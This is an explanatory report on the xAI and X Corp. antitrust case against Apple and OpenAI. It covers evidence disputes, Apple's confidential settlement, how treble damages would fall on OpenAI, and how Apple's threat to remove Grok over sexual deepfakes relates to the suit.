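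The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, as the company disclosed in a footnote, so he has an interest in helping it. He may also have a grievance against xAI, because he may be the unnamed senior finance executive it accused in a separate trade secrets suit. xAI alleged that the executive quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" to use its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit. OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* (2025) quotes that accusation and denies it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the trade secrets suit for a second time in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She did so because xAI had not alleged enough against OpenAI, so her ruling is little help in judging how reliable he is as a witness.

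His account of xAI's habits is more convincing than his account of Musk's motives. He could see the deletion settings on his own conversations, but he only inferred from their dealings that Musk chose those settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved." Many people use Signal to guard against hackers and leaks.

OpenAI also pointed to evidence that doesn't depend on the finance chief. Musk recommended Signal publicly in 2021 and promoted XChat's "vanishing messages" in June 2025. In 2022, during Twitter's suit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge concluded that people whose files were at issue had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. In September 2025, the judge in Musk's case against Sam Altman wrote that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk produced. These rulings concern other cases,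 but they make the finance chief's description easier to believe.

A company must preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, so whether xAI broke any rule depends on when it should have expected this one. OpenAI put that date at 10 June 2024, when Musk attacked the ChatGPT integration, but his posts that day were about privacy. OpenAI has a better argument about the summer of 2025. Musk publicly threatened legal action on 11 August, and his companies sued two weeks later. The complaint was detailed enough that they had probably begun preparing it earlier, though how much earlier is not public.

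Musk's companies have given only partial answers. In November 2025 OpenAI asked them to admit that Musk and their staff had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. In December they refused to answer, calling the question irrelevant. On 31 December they denied the claim, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. They marked both answers confidential, so the public has only OpenAI's description of them. If that description is accurate, the denial is weak, because a company could easily be unaware of messages that have already disappeared.

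OpenAI asked the court to treat the answers as admissions, order xAI's executives to stop using disappearing messages for business, and appoint a neutral expert to investigate. It left harsher penalties for later. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that the loss of messages has harmed the other side may order steps to repair the harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable, or throw out the case, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

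The court had not ruled when 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* covered the motion, and no ruling or written reply from xAI has surfaced since. OpenAI's web page about Musk says he failed to get its source code but doesn't mention a ruling in its favor on the messages. OpenAI would probably have publicized a severe penalty against xAI, so the omission is weak evidence that the court had not imposed one when OpenAI last updated the page.

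### The rulings of May and June 2026

Ray decided a large group of requests on 13 May. 9to5Mac's *Court grants Musk’s bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit* quotes much of his order:

| Who asked | What they wanted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's companies | Files of Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software | Granted, because he was probably a key decision-maker |
| Musk's companies | Files of Tim Cook | Refused, because they had not shown that he held unique evidence |
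| Musk's companies | Documents about Apple's partnership with Google | Granted only for documents that mention possible exclusivity |
| Musk's companies | Another Apple employee's files on iPhone sales | Refused as far beyond the claims in the case |
| Musk's companies | Apple's policies on its own employees' use of AI | Refused, because the link to the claims was unclear |
| OpenAI | Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX, his texts and his XChat accounts | Granted |

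The Google documents could be the most useful of these. If Apple's negotiators discussed whether the OpenAI contract allowed a second provider, their notes would be better evidence about exclusivity than either side's description in court. Apple had until 17 June to hand over the documents, but they have not become public.

The refusal over iPhone sales set back the smartphone half of the suit. Ray wrote that documents about smartphone competition "writ large" went well outside the claims, although one of those claims is that Apple monopolizes smartphones. Musk's companies could still use published sales figures and hire economists, but Apple's internal documents about its competitors would have been more persuasive.

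In April, Apple also asked the court to bar Musk's companies from questioning Cook and another senior executive under oath before trial (Jarvis, 2026, *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal*). Ray's May ruling covered only Cook's files. But US courts often excuse a chief executive from such questioning when other people know the same facts, and Ray had just found no sign that Cook knew anything unique.

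Musk's lawyers resisted handing over emails from his Tesla and SpaceX accounts, arguing that they did not represent either company and so could not control the accounts. Pittman rejected their objection on 2 June, according to AppleInsider's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX, Tesla email accounts must be handed over*. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes his reasoning. xAI's finance chief had sent company financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, and Pittman thought this alone was enough to require a search.

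Those emails could also affect the dispute over disappearing messages. The former finance chief swore that he discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat. If he sent the emailed updates himself, that was an exaggeration, but a successor may have sent them. Either way, some of xAI's internal discussion survived outside the messaging apps. That gives OpenAI another source of evidence and may reduce the harm it can claim from any deletions.

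Both sides complained of obstruction. In April X Corp. said that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests, even though depositions were due to start that month, according to Law360. In late May OpenAI said that Musk's companies had handed over only a meager amount of his communications (Vickers, 2026, *OpenAI, Apple renew bid for X to produce Musk's messages*). The same day, a judge ordered X Corp. to offer 20 employees for extra depositions because the court had already granted X Corp. extra depositions (Eslinger, 2026, *'Sauce For The Goose'*).

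### Evidence from abroad and from former staff

Musk's companies also looked for evidence about super apps in Asia, where they are well established. A US court can't order a foreign company with no US presence to open its files, so it sends a request to that country's authorities under an international treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention. The Texas court approved the requests, but in January 2026 South Korea refused to require Kakao, which runs one of the country's main super apps, to hand over documents. 9to5Mac reported that South Korea considered the request disproportionate and too broad. Singapore later refused requests aimed at Singaporean companies, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026).

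These refusals hurt the super app argument, the part of the case that most needed outside evidence because Musk's companies have no finished super app. Kakao's records might have shown whether its users switch phones more readily than other people do.

In February the Texas court also refused to add Jan Leike to the list of people whose files OpenAI had to search. Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and left for Anthropic in 2024. The court found that he had taken no part in the Apple project and that his documents were at most minimally relevant.

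### What is still not public

The Apple-OpenAI contract is the most important evidence in the case file, but the public still knows it only through the companies' descriptions. Apple had already denied that the contract was exclusive, and OpenAI called the integration "non-exclusive" in its February brief. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but misdescribing the contract to a judge would be very risky because opposing lawyers can demand to see it.

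None of the reported rulings concerns how Apple handled updates to the Grok app. Apple's App Review records and xAI's submission dates could show whether Grok waited longer than ChatGPT, but neither side has published them.

Meanwhile, in July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in another court over trade secrets, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The suit can't show what the two companies agreed in 2024, but it weakens the argument that they are still protecting each other's monopolies.

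Pittman had left their main legal arguments for summary judgment. Katz reported on 14 September that the claims against OpenAI were continuing.

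## Why did the case against Apple end, and what is left against OpenAI?

Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 after reaching a confidential settlement. Neither side has explained why it settled. OpenAI now has to defend the case alone, and if it loses, it may have to pay for harm that Apple allegedly helped to cause.

### Four days in September

On Monday 14 September, lawyers for X Corp. and xAI told the court that their clients had "resolved their claims in this Action" against Apple. Apple did not oppose the request to dismiss those claims, and Judge Pittman granted it the same day, Katz reported. The lawyers gave no reasons in the filing and did not say whether there was a settlement, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

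OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms of the settlement. It argued that the terms might undermine the claims it still faced, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. It said it had taken no part in the settlement and did not know the terms.

Pittman then ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of the agreement to read in private (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He had already approved Apple's exit when AppleInsider published *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) on 16 September, although the headline suggests the exit was in doubt. The open question was whether OpenAI could see the agreement.

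On 17 September, Judge Pittman refused to let OpenAI see X's confidential settlement with Apple (Mendes, *Judge rejects OpenAI’s bid to see X’s confidential settlement with Apple*, 2026). *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple’s confidential settlement with Elon Musk’s X* (MacDailyNews, 2026) gives the fullest account. Pittman found nothing in the agreement "relevant to the issues to be decided at summary judgment or trial". He also stressed that courts have long preferred to keep settlements confidential, because companies might otherwise be less willing to settle.

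His ruling hints at the terms. Under the federal rules of evidence, neither side can use a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid or invalid, but a lawyer can use it to show that a witness is biased. If Apple had promised to help Musk's companies at trial, OpenAI would have had a good reason to see that promise, so the ruling makes such a promise less likely. The ruling is weak evidence about whether Apple paid anything, because a judge normally considers a settlement payment only after a verdict. Any payment by Apple could reduce what OpenAI owes, so MacDailyNews went too far in commenting that nothing in the agreement helps OpenAI's case.

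Musk's companies can't bring the same claims against Apple again, because Pittman dismissed those claims "with prejudice", meaning permanently. They could probably still sue over something Apple does later. In *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955), the Supreme Court let a cinema poster supplier sue again over later conduct, even though its first antitrust suit had been settled and dismissed with prejudice. The Court did so partly because barring the new suit would have given the defendants some immunity for future violations.

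### What is known about the motives

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding. It doesn't show whether Apple broke the law, whether the claims were baseless, or who, if anyone, paid.

Companies often settle after discovery closes, when both sides know what evidence they have and the expensive work of summary judgment and trial is about to begin. The case against Apple had reached that point, which may explain why the two sides settled in September. It doesn't explain why Musk's companies settled with Apple and not with OpenAI.

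Several other explanations fit the public facts, though no direct evidence supports any of them:

- Musk's companies may have lost confidence in the smartphone half of the case. They had failed to get Apple's documents about iPhone sales and records from Asian super apps. But Apple was also a defendant in the stronger half, about chatbots.
- Apple may have given Grok a place in Siri, or Musk's companies may have decided that Apple's plan to open Siri to other chatbots already gave them enough. A promise about Grok would have been useful to OpenAI as evidence that rivals are no longer shut out, so Pittman's ruling is weak evidence against it.
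- Musk may simply care more about OpenAI. His dispute with the company goes back years, while Apple distributes his apps to iPhone owners.

The last explanation is plausible because it accounts for why the case ended against Apple but not against OpenAI. It is still only a guess about Musk's priorities, and it does not explain what Apple gained beyond an end to the case.

### Apple's own suit against OpenAI

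In July Apple accused OpenAI of working with former Apple employees to misappropriate confidential information and speed up its hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. By September the two companies had spent about two months defending the ChatGPT deal together in Texas while fighting each other in court in California.

That dispute has since grown. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reported that in October a judge gave Apple access to testimony from OpenAI employees and to some related documents, though not to everything it wanted. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation in return, alleging that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file claims of its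 own (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

The trade secrets suit is weak evidence about why Apple settled. The quarrel may have made Apple more willing to leave OpenAI to face the Texas case alone, but a company offered good terms would probably settle even if it got on well with its co-defendant.

It might matter more at trial, where OpenAI could cite it against the claim that Apple and OpenAI protect each other's monopolies. Musk's companies could answer that the two got on well enough when they made the deal in 2024. Apple is still defending itself against the Justice Department's antitrust case in New Jersey, so it has its own reason to keep denying that the deal was exclusive.

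### How Apple's settlement affects what OpenAI might pay

US antitrust law is hard on a defendant that stays in a case after its alleged partner settles. Four rules produce this result.

Companies that break antitrust law together are each liable for the whole loss, so Musk's companies could have collected an entire award from OpenAI even if Apple had stayed in the case and lost too. Settling with Apple did not release OpenAI. In *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a company that settles with one alleged conspirator releases only those it intends to release, and Musk's companies said expressly that their claims against OpenAI would continue.

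Next, the judge triples the loss that the jury finds.

The judge triples the damages before deducting what the other defendant has already paid. The Ninth Circuit took this approach in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957) and the Fourth Circuit in *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982). If courts deducted first, each dollar of a settlement would reduce the final award by three dollars, and plaintiffs would be much less willing to settle.

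Finally, OpenAI could not make Apple pay a share of any damages. The Supreme Court settled this in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), where a construction company accused a concrete supplier of fixing prices with its competitors. The supplier wanted those competitors to pay part of any damages. The Court recognized fairness arguments on both sides but held that only Congress could create a right to make them contribute. Congress has not done so for antitrust damages.

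Suppose, using invented numbers, that Apple paid $30 million to settle and a jury finds that the ChatGPT deal cost Musk's companies $100 million.

1. The judge triples the loss: $100 million × 3 = $300 million.
2. The judge deducts Apple's payment: $300 million − $30 million = $270 million.
3. OpenAI pays the $270 million, plus the legal costs of Musk's companies, and recovers nothing from Apple.

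If Apple had stayed in the case, lost and paid half the damages, OpenAI would have owed $150 million. The next table shows how the amount OpenAI would owe depends on the size of the settlement, again assuming a loss of $100 million, and its last column shows why the order of the calculation matters.

| Apple's payment | OpenAI owes | If courts deducted before tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 million | $300 million |
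| $30 million | $270 million | $210 million |
| $100 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI could therefore owe nothing even after losing, but only if Apple had paid at least three times the loss the jury found. If Apple settled by giving Musk's companies something other than money, such as a place for Grok, OpenAI might ask the judge to estimate its dollar value, which would be much harder than subtracting a payment.

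These rules put pressure on OpenAI to settle as well. Even if OpenAI thought it had only a 10 percent chance of losing, the hypothetical $270 million award would mean an expected cost of $27 million, plus its own lawyers' fees. But OpenAI may also have reason to fight, since a settlement could encourage Musk to sue again.

OpenAI may also have some protection through an agreement with Apple. Co-defendants sometimes agree in advance how to split an award, or one company promises in a business contract to cover the other's legal losses. The ruling in *Texas Industries* does not cancel such agreements, but there is no public sign that Apple and OpenAI made one.

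OpenAI shares liability for harm from an agreement it joined, but not for what Apple did by itself. If Apple's staff delayed Grok's updates or kept Grok out of "Must-Have Apps" without OpenAI's involvement, Musk's companies can't recover the resulting losses from OpenAI. Their economists would have to separate the effect of the ChatGPT deal from the effect of Apple's App Store decisions, which is difficult because both allegedly kept people from using Grok.

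### Can the court still change what Siri does?

Musk's companies also asked for a court order to stop the conduct. Apple controls Siri, so its exit from the case limits what such an order could achieve.

A federal court order binds the parties, the people who work for them, and others who know of the order and act together with them. If Pittman forbade OpenAI to keep an exclusive arrangement, Apple could be punished for helping OpenAI evade that order. But he could not use the case against OpenAI to make Apple offer Grok. The Supreme Court said in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that courts may not issue orders so broad that they control people who act independently and whose rights have not been decided in court.

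He could still order OpenAI not to enforce any exclusive terms, not to sign new ones, and not to reward Apple for leaving out competitors. In September 2025, for example, Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, browser, assistant and Gemini app. Apple was Google's most important distribution partner but was not a defendant. That order left Apple free to choose Google, and an order against OpenAI would similarly leave Apple free to choose ChatGPT.

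Pittman could in theory go further and make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from Siri. That would remove a feature from iPhones without giving their owners Grok, so he would need strong evidence that it would restore competition. If the contract was never exclusive, as Apple and OpenAI say, there may be nothing for him to cancel. Damages are therefore mainly what is still at stake in the Texas case.

Regulators could act on Siri directly, at least in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest digital platforms, covers virtual assistants, but Constantin reported that the European Commission had not yet applied it to any. In March, European broadcasters asked the Commission to apply it to assistants including Siri. In April, the Commission concluded that the law was "well-suited" to the rise of AI and needed no amendment. The Commission could regulate Siri without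 a new law, but it would first have to bring Siri under the existing one. Any new duties would apply in Europe, not in the US market at issue in Fort Worth.

### The remaining claims

Apple's exit removed one claim entirely and left OpenAI as the only defendant on the others:

| Original claim | What remains |
|---|---|
| An agreement that restrains trade | The claim against OpenAI |
| Monopolization of smartphones | Nothing, because Musk's companies brought this claim only against Apple |
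| Monopolization of chatbots | The claim against OpenAI |
| Texas antitrust law | The claim against OpenAI |

A plaintiff can challenge an agreement between companies without suing all of them. The Supreme Court said in *Temple v. Synthes* (1990) that people harmed by several wrongdoers need not sue them all in one lawsuit. Musk's companies must still prove what Apple agreed to, even though Apple is no longer a defendant.

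Jurors may find the case easier to follow without the smartphone claim. But that claim also supplied Apple's alleged motive, a fear of super apps. Musk's companies can still argue that Apple had this motive, though OpenAI's plans for its own device make the argument less convincing.

OpenAI can also put more blame on Apple now that Apple has no lawyers in court to object. It could say that it offered ChatGPT and Apple alone decided which other chatbots to add and when. That defence is strong if the contract contains no promise of exclusivity, but if it does, OpenAI can't easily blame Apple for keeping a promise that OpenAI had accepted.

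Apple's witnesses may appear only on video. A US court generally can't force someone to travel more than 100 miles to a trial in another state, and most of the Apple employees involved probably work in California. Defendants usually send their own executives to persuade the jury, but Apple is no longer a defendant. If the employees don't attend, lawyers can play their recorded testimony.

### Summary judgment and the trial

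OpenAI plans to ask Pittman for summary judgment before any trial, an approach he seemed to prefer in November 2025. He has given the company extra time to prepare the request, according to MacDailyNews.

OpenAI is most likely to rely on *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986), in which American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to drive them out of business with low prices. The Supreme Court held that evidence equally consistent with independent conduct is not enough to prove a conspiracy. Apple had an obvious independent reason to start with one well-known chatbot. If the only evidence from Musk's companies is ChatGPT's place as the sole chatbot in Siri, OpenAI should have a good chance of winning the agreement claim. A contract term or an internal message showing that OpenAI demanded exclusivity would make a trial much more likely.

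The trial date has moved more than once. Pittman first put the case on a four-week trial schedule beginning on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). By the time of the settlement dispute, the court was discussing January, and the date is now March 2027. The 26 November article by 华尔街见闻 mentions no ruling on summary judgment, so a decision for OpenAI could still cancel or narrow the trial.

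Gary Bornstein, co-head of litigation at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, will lead OpenAI's legal team. He is also lead counsel for Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, in its long case against Apple over the App Store. Apple's exit spares him from working alongside its lawyers, which could have been awkward. OpenAI has also hired Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, whose lawyers on the case include Stephen DiPrima and Kevin Schwartz.

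John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead the legal team for Musk's companies. His firm worked on the case against Harvard that led the Supreme Court to end race-conscious college admissions. Lawyers from Axinn Veltrop and Stone Hilton also represent the companies.

### Musk's other suits against OpenAI

Musk has already lost two cases against OpenAI in California this year, but neither result says much about the antitrust claims.

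In the first, Musk accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's founding purpose. A nine-member jury in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jurors reached their unanimous verdict in less than two hours, according to LawFuel's *The OpenAI Defense*. They found that Musk had sued too late, which also defeated his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders.

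The jury may have considered more than a technicality, even though it decided quickly. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the timing defence largely overlapped with the defence on the substance of the claims. Her colleague William Savitt said Musk was the only witness who testified that Altman and Brockman had made him false promises in 2017 and 2018. Both lawyers had an interest in presenting the victory as broad, but a jury deciding when Musk should have known of a betrayal would have had to hear much of the same history.

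OpenAI can't expect to win in Fort Worth the same way. Private companies have four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages, and Musk's companies sued about 14 months after Apple and OpenAI announced the integration.

The jury will also have more power than the one in Oakland. That jury's verdict was only advisory, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* explained before the trial, and it took effect because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. In an antitrust case for damages, the plaintiffs have a constitutional right to a jury's decision, which the Supreme Court protected in *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959). Pittman could overturn a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached, but not one he merely disagreed with. He alone would decide whether to order OpenAI to change its conduct, though he would have to accept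 the facts the jury had found.

xAI's second defeat came on 15 June, when Judge Lin dismissed its trade secrets case against OpenAI without letting it revise the complaint again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the revised complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. In July OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees from xAI, Stanciuc reported.

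The antitrust case has gone further than the trade secrets case, because Pittman let it continue to discovery, without explaining why. Musk's companies now have the contract between Apple and OpenAI, which they lacked when they sued, and they chose to continue against OpenAI after seeing it. They may have found useful evidence in the contract, or they may think even a weak case is worth pursuing because any damages would be tripled.

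## How are the two disputes related?

When Apple's removal warning became public in April 2026, the company was facing nearly opposite complaints about Grok. Musk's companies had accused Apple in court of delaying the app's updates, while critics of the sexual deepfakes were asking why Apple had left it in the store. Both disputes concern Apple's control of the iPhone, but no public evidence shows that either changed the outcome of the other.

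### The comparison in the press

Few outlets covered the two disputes together. Leeman wrote in *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store*, on the news site Mediaite, that X and xAI were suing Apple for "unfairly dragging out Grok's review process", which Apple denied. MacRumors, 9to5Mac, The Next Web and heise covered Apple's threat without mentioning the lawsuit.

Leeman did not mention OpenAI or the ChatGPT integration, the main subject of the suit. He also left out the date of the complaint, so readers could easily assume that Musk's companies were suing over the January reviews. An earlier 9to5Mac article, *New filings reveal what Elon Musk’s lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI is really about*, had said that the suit had less to do with Grok's visibility in the App Store than Musk's posts suggested.

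Outlets also disagreed about which way Apple was biased. heise reported the suspicion that Apple is lenient with rich developers. MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* (2026) reported the opposite criticism, that the threat was selective enforcement or a surrender to political pressure. The site says it uses Grok daily and recommends it.

Apple might have both unfairly held up harmless updates to Grok in 2025 and tolerated harm from the app for too long in 2026.

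### The January rejections as evidence

Musk's companies sued before the January rejections, so the rejections can't be the delays alleged in their complaint. But federal rules let a plaintiff ask the judge for permission to add later events to a complaint. Musk's companies could also have offered the rejections as further evidence of a pattern.

They would have had trouble showing that Apple's stated reason was a pretext, given how many sexualized images Grok had posted. Two rejections in a month are also weak evidence of hostility. Apple said it reviewed more than 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million, about one in four.

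Unequal treatment would be a better argument. In December 2025, Wired reported that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. If Apple knew of this and made no demands of OpenAI or Google, Musk's companies could say that Apple enforced its rules only against Grok. Apple could answer that Grok was publicly posting millions of such pictures. It is not publicly known whether Apple raised the matter with OpenAI or Google.

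The warning might have helped Musk's companies most against Apple and OpenAI's argument that the ChatGPT integration shuts nobody out because iPhone owners can install Grok from the App Store. It showed that Grok needs Apple's permission to stay there, which makes the App Store a less secure alternative to a place in Siri. However, Apple never removed Grok, and Grok's website would have stayed available if it had.

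Apple could have used the same events as evidence that safety is a real reason to treat chatbots differently. It had already cited safety in its motion to dismiss the suit, which it filed four months before these events. Answers given through Siri also reflect on Apple more directly than those from an app someone chose to download, so Apple could reasonably set a higher standard for Siri than for the App Store.

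But the January events can't explain why Apple chose OpenAI in June 2024, when Grok did not make images and had no iPhone app of its own. Even in 2026, Apple could have addressed the danger by adding Grok to Siri without its image tools.

The safety argument is stronger against a smaller claim in the complaint, that Apple refused to feature Grok when xAI added Imagine. The Verge reported in early August 2025 that Imagine's "spicy" setting had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity. Before Musk's companies sued, Apple therefore already had a good reason not to promote the app, though no public record shows that this was its reason.

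The rejections might still help OpenAI when a jury considers damages. If Apple would have kept Grok out of Siri in early 2026 for safety reasons anyway, the ChatGPT deal caused xAI no losses in those months. OpenAI would probably need an Apple witness to prove this, because courts generally restrict the use of out-of-court statements such as Apple's letter to the senators. Musk's lawyers could also ask Judge Pittman to exclude the subject, arguing that sexual images of women and children would prejudice the jury.

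The public filings from that period give no sign that anyone raised it. The January order on source code by the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas does not mention deepfakes or rejected updates. Neither does the account of events in OpenAI's February brief on disappearing messages. These omissions are weak evidence that nobody did, because both documents deal with other matters and OpenAI may not have known about the warning before April.

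Magistrate Judge Ray's order suggests that the rejections would have been a side issue. He wrote that the claim of unlawful exclusion from iOS "sets the boundaries of relevant discovery in this case". App Review decides what may enter the App Store, while the integration is part of iOS.

### Three possible links

The lawsuit could have affected how Apple treated Grok in January, and the warning could have affected the settlement in September. Each idea implies something that outsiders might be able to observe:

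| Possible link | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The suit made Apple lenient | Apple treats Grok more gently than similar apps whose owners are not suing it |
| The suit made Apple strict | Apple treats Grok more harshly than other chatbots that make similar images, and is also harsh toward X, because X Corp. is a plaintiff too |
| The warning led to the settlement | The two sides make peace soon after January, or Apple changes how it reviews Grok after September |

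### Did the suit make Apple lenient?

The lawsuit gave Apple a reason to be cautious about removing Grok. Musk's companies could have told the court that Apple did it to punish them for suing and to remove a competitor of its partner, OpenAI.

Apple gave Grok several chances and kept it in the store throughout. But heise noted that people had earlier suspected Apple of similar leniency toward Meta's apps. Google also kept Grok in its store, although Musk's companies had not sued Google over ChatGPT. A general reluctance to remove popular apps would explain both companies' conduct, even if the lawsuit had no influence.

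Musk's political influence is another possible explanation. In January, iDrop News' *Is Apple’s ‘Safe’ App Store a Myth?* described Apple and Google as "seemingly paralyzed by the fear of going up against the Musk empire". That fear could have existed without the suit, and it would explain Google's inaction as well as Apple's.

Apple's treatment of Tumblr gives this suspicion some support. In 2018 Apple removed the Tumblr app over child sexual abuse material and let it return about a month later. Like Grok, Tumblr was a popular app with many ordinary uses, but its owner was not suing Apple. Still, a single case from eight years earlier can't show that the lawsuit explains the different treatment, because Apple's managers, its rules and the political climate had also changed.

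Apple's dispute with Epic Games suggests that it could have defended removing Grok in court. In August 2020, Apple removed *Fortnite* because Epic had added its own payment system in breach of the App Store rules. Epic sued the same day. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to order Apple to restore the game, partly because Epic had knowingly broken the rules and could fix the problem itself. But she stopped Apple from cutting off Unreal Engine, the software Epic supplies to other game makers. A judge taking the same approach might have let Apple remove Grok for a documented breach but objected if Apple had also removed X after X fixed its violations.

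Apple also had a recent reason to be careful. In May 2025 it put off reviewing a new version of *Fortnite* while it appealed a ruling in the Epic case. Gonzalez Rogers told Apple to resolve the matter or send the official responsible to her courtroom. *Fortnite* was back in the US store the next day. This would have shown Apple's lawyers that a judge may react sharply if App Review decisions seem to depend on a lawsuit.

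### Did the suit make Apple strict?

Apple's treatment of X is the best evidence that it was not retaliating for the lawsuit. X Corp. is the first plaintiff named in the suit, and the same parent company owned both apps, yet Apple approved X while it was still rejecting Grok. If Apple had wanted to punish Musk for suing, X was the more prominent target, and the senators had already asked Apple to remove it.

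Apple also approved Grok before xAI had fully solved the problem. Journalists were still getting sexual deepfakes from Grok in February, so a company looking for an excuse to remove an opponent's app could have kept rejecting it.

MacDailyNews argued that many AI tools had similar problems and that Grok drew more attention partly because of Musk's fame and politics. That may be true of the press and the senators. Apple wrote that it had acted after complaints and news coverage, so the publicity could have drawn its attention to Grok even if it had no hostile motive. Wired's findings about ChatGPT and Gemini also leave some room to suspect favoritism, because Apple might have treated Grok fairly under its rules and still been more lenient with its partners.

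The privacy of App Review makes this harder to judge. Apple's silence doesn't favor any of the three explanations, because Apple normally keeps these exchanges private. It would also have kept quiet if it was being lenient, to avoid admitting that it was offering an app it had found in breach of its rules, or if it was being vindictive, to avoid an accusation of retaliation.

The letter to the senators has a similar limitation, because Apple wrote it to defend itself and chose what to include. The senators had asked for an answer by 23 January, according to iDrop News, and Apple replied a week late, by which time it could report that Grok had improved. The delay may have been ordinary slowness, or Apple may have wanted to wait until the matter was closed.

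Both pressures may also have influenced Apple at the same time. Apple's lawyers could have urged restraint while other employees were angry with Musk, and the result might have looked much like an ordinary review.

### Did the warning lead to the settlement?

The timing suggests that the threat of removal did not frighten Musk's companies into giving up the lawsuit. Apple approved Grok by 30 January and settled on 14 September, seven and a half months later, and the two sides kept fighting over evidence in between. If the threat had frightened the companies into giving up, they would more likely have done so in January or February.

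Other events were closer in time to the settlement. *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported Apple's suit against OpenAI on 10 July. By then Apple had announced its rebuilt Siri, and the Texas case was moving toward summary judgment. None of them explains the settlement by itself, but each is a likelier influence than a review that had ended in January.

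The settlement could still cover App Review. Pittman's ruling on the confidential terms leaves open the possibility that Apple promised to review Grok's updates faster, because such a promise might be irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI.

Apple's stricter App Store rules of October make it less likely that Apple promised to tolerate sexual deepfakes from Grok, because it would have had to exempt Grok from those rules. The rules provide little evidence about whether Apple promised quicker reviews or a better place in its editorial features.

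### The safety defence

The disputes are more clearly connected by how Apple justifies its control of the iPhone. Apple says it checks apps to protect users, and it has used that argument against competitors and regulators for years.

Apple gave safety as a reason for choosing which apps to promote months before it rejected Grok's updates. In its first answer to Musk, in August 2025, Apple said that its experts choose featured apps by "objective criteria" and that its goal is "safe discovery for users", according to BGR's *Apple Refutes Elon Musk's Claim Of App Store Bias Against Grok*.

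The argument helped Apple defeat most of Epic's case. Epic wanted Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit accepted that better privacy and security help the iPhone compete with other phones, and held that Epic had not proved Apple could get these benefits in a less restrictive way.

The three senators who wrote to Apple in January warned that inaction over Grok would undermine this defence. They also quoted Apple's description of the App Store as a "safe and trusted place", iDrop News reported.

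Their warning could mean that App Review brings smaller benefits than Apple says, because a harmful app stayed in the store. It could also mean that safety is not Apple's real reason for control, because Apple enforces the rules only when that suits it.

Apple has a good answer to the argument that App Review's failures reduce its benefits. A court would compare App Review with what would happen without it, and an imperfect check can still be better than none. Apple won on the safety question in the Epic case even though the judges knew about serious failures. One of Apple's fraud specialists had compared App Review to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". Apple could also point to the changes xAI made in January after Apple demanded them, though governments were pressing xAI at the same time.

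The charge of selective enforcement is more dangerous to Apple. Cook told Congress in 2020 that Apple's rules "apply evenly to everyone", and in April a MacRumors reader quoted those words to accuse Apple of favouring X. In its 2024 antitrust case, the Justice Department called Apple's privacy and security justifications an "elastic shield" that stretches or contracts to suit Apple's business. Apple quickly removed apps for tracking immigration officers but was patient with Grok, which gives that accusation some support. But this difference in treatment concerns political pressure on Apple, and a government lawyer would still have to show that Apple also bends its rules to hurt competitors.

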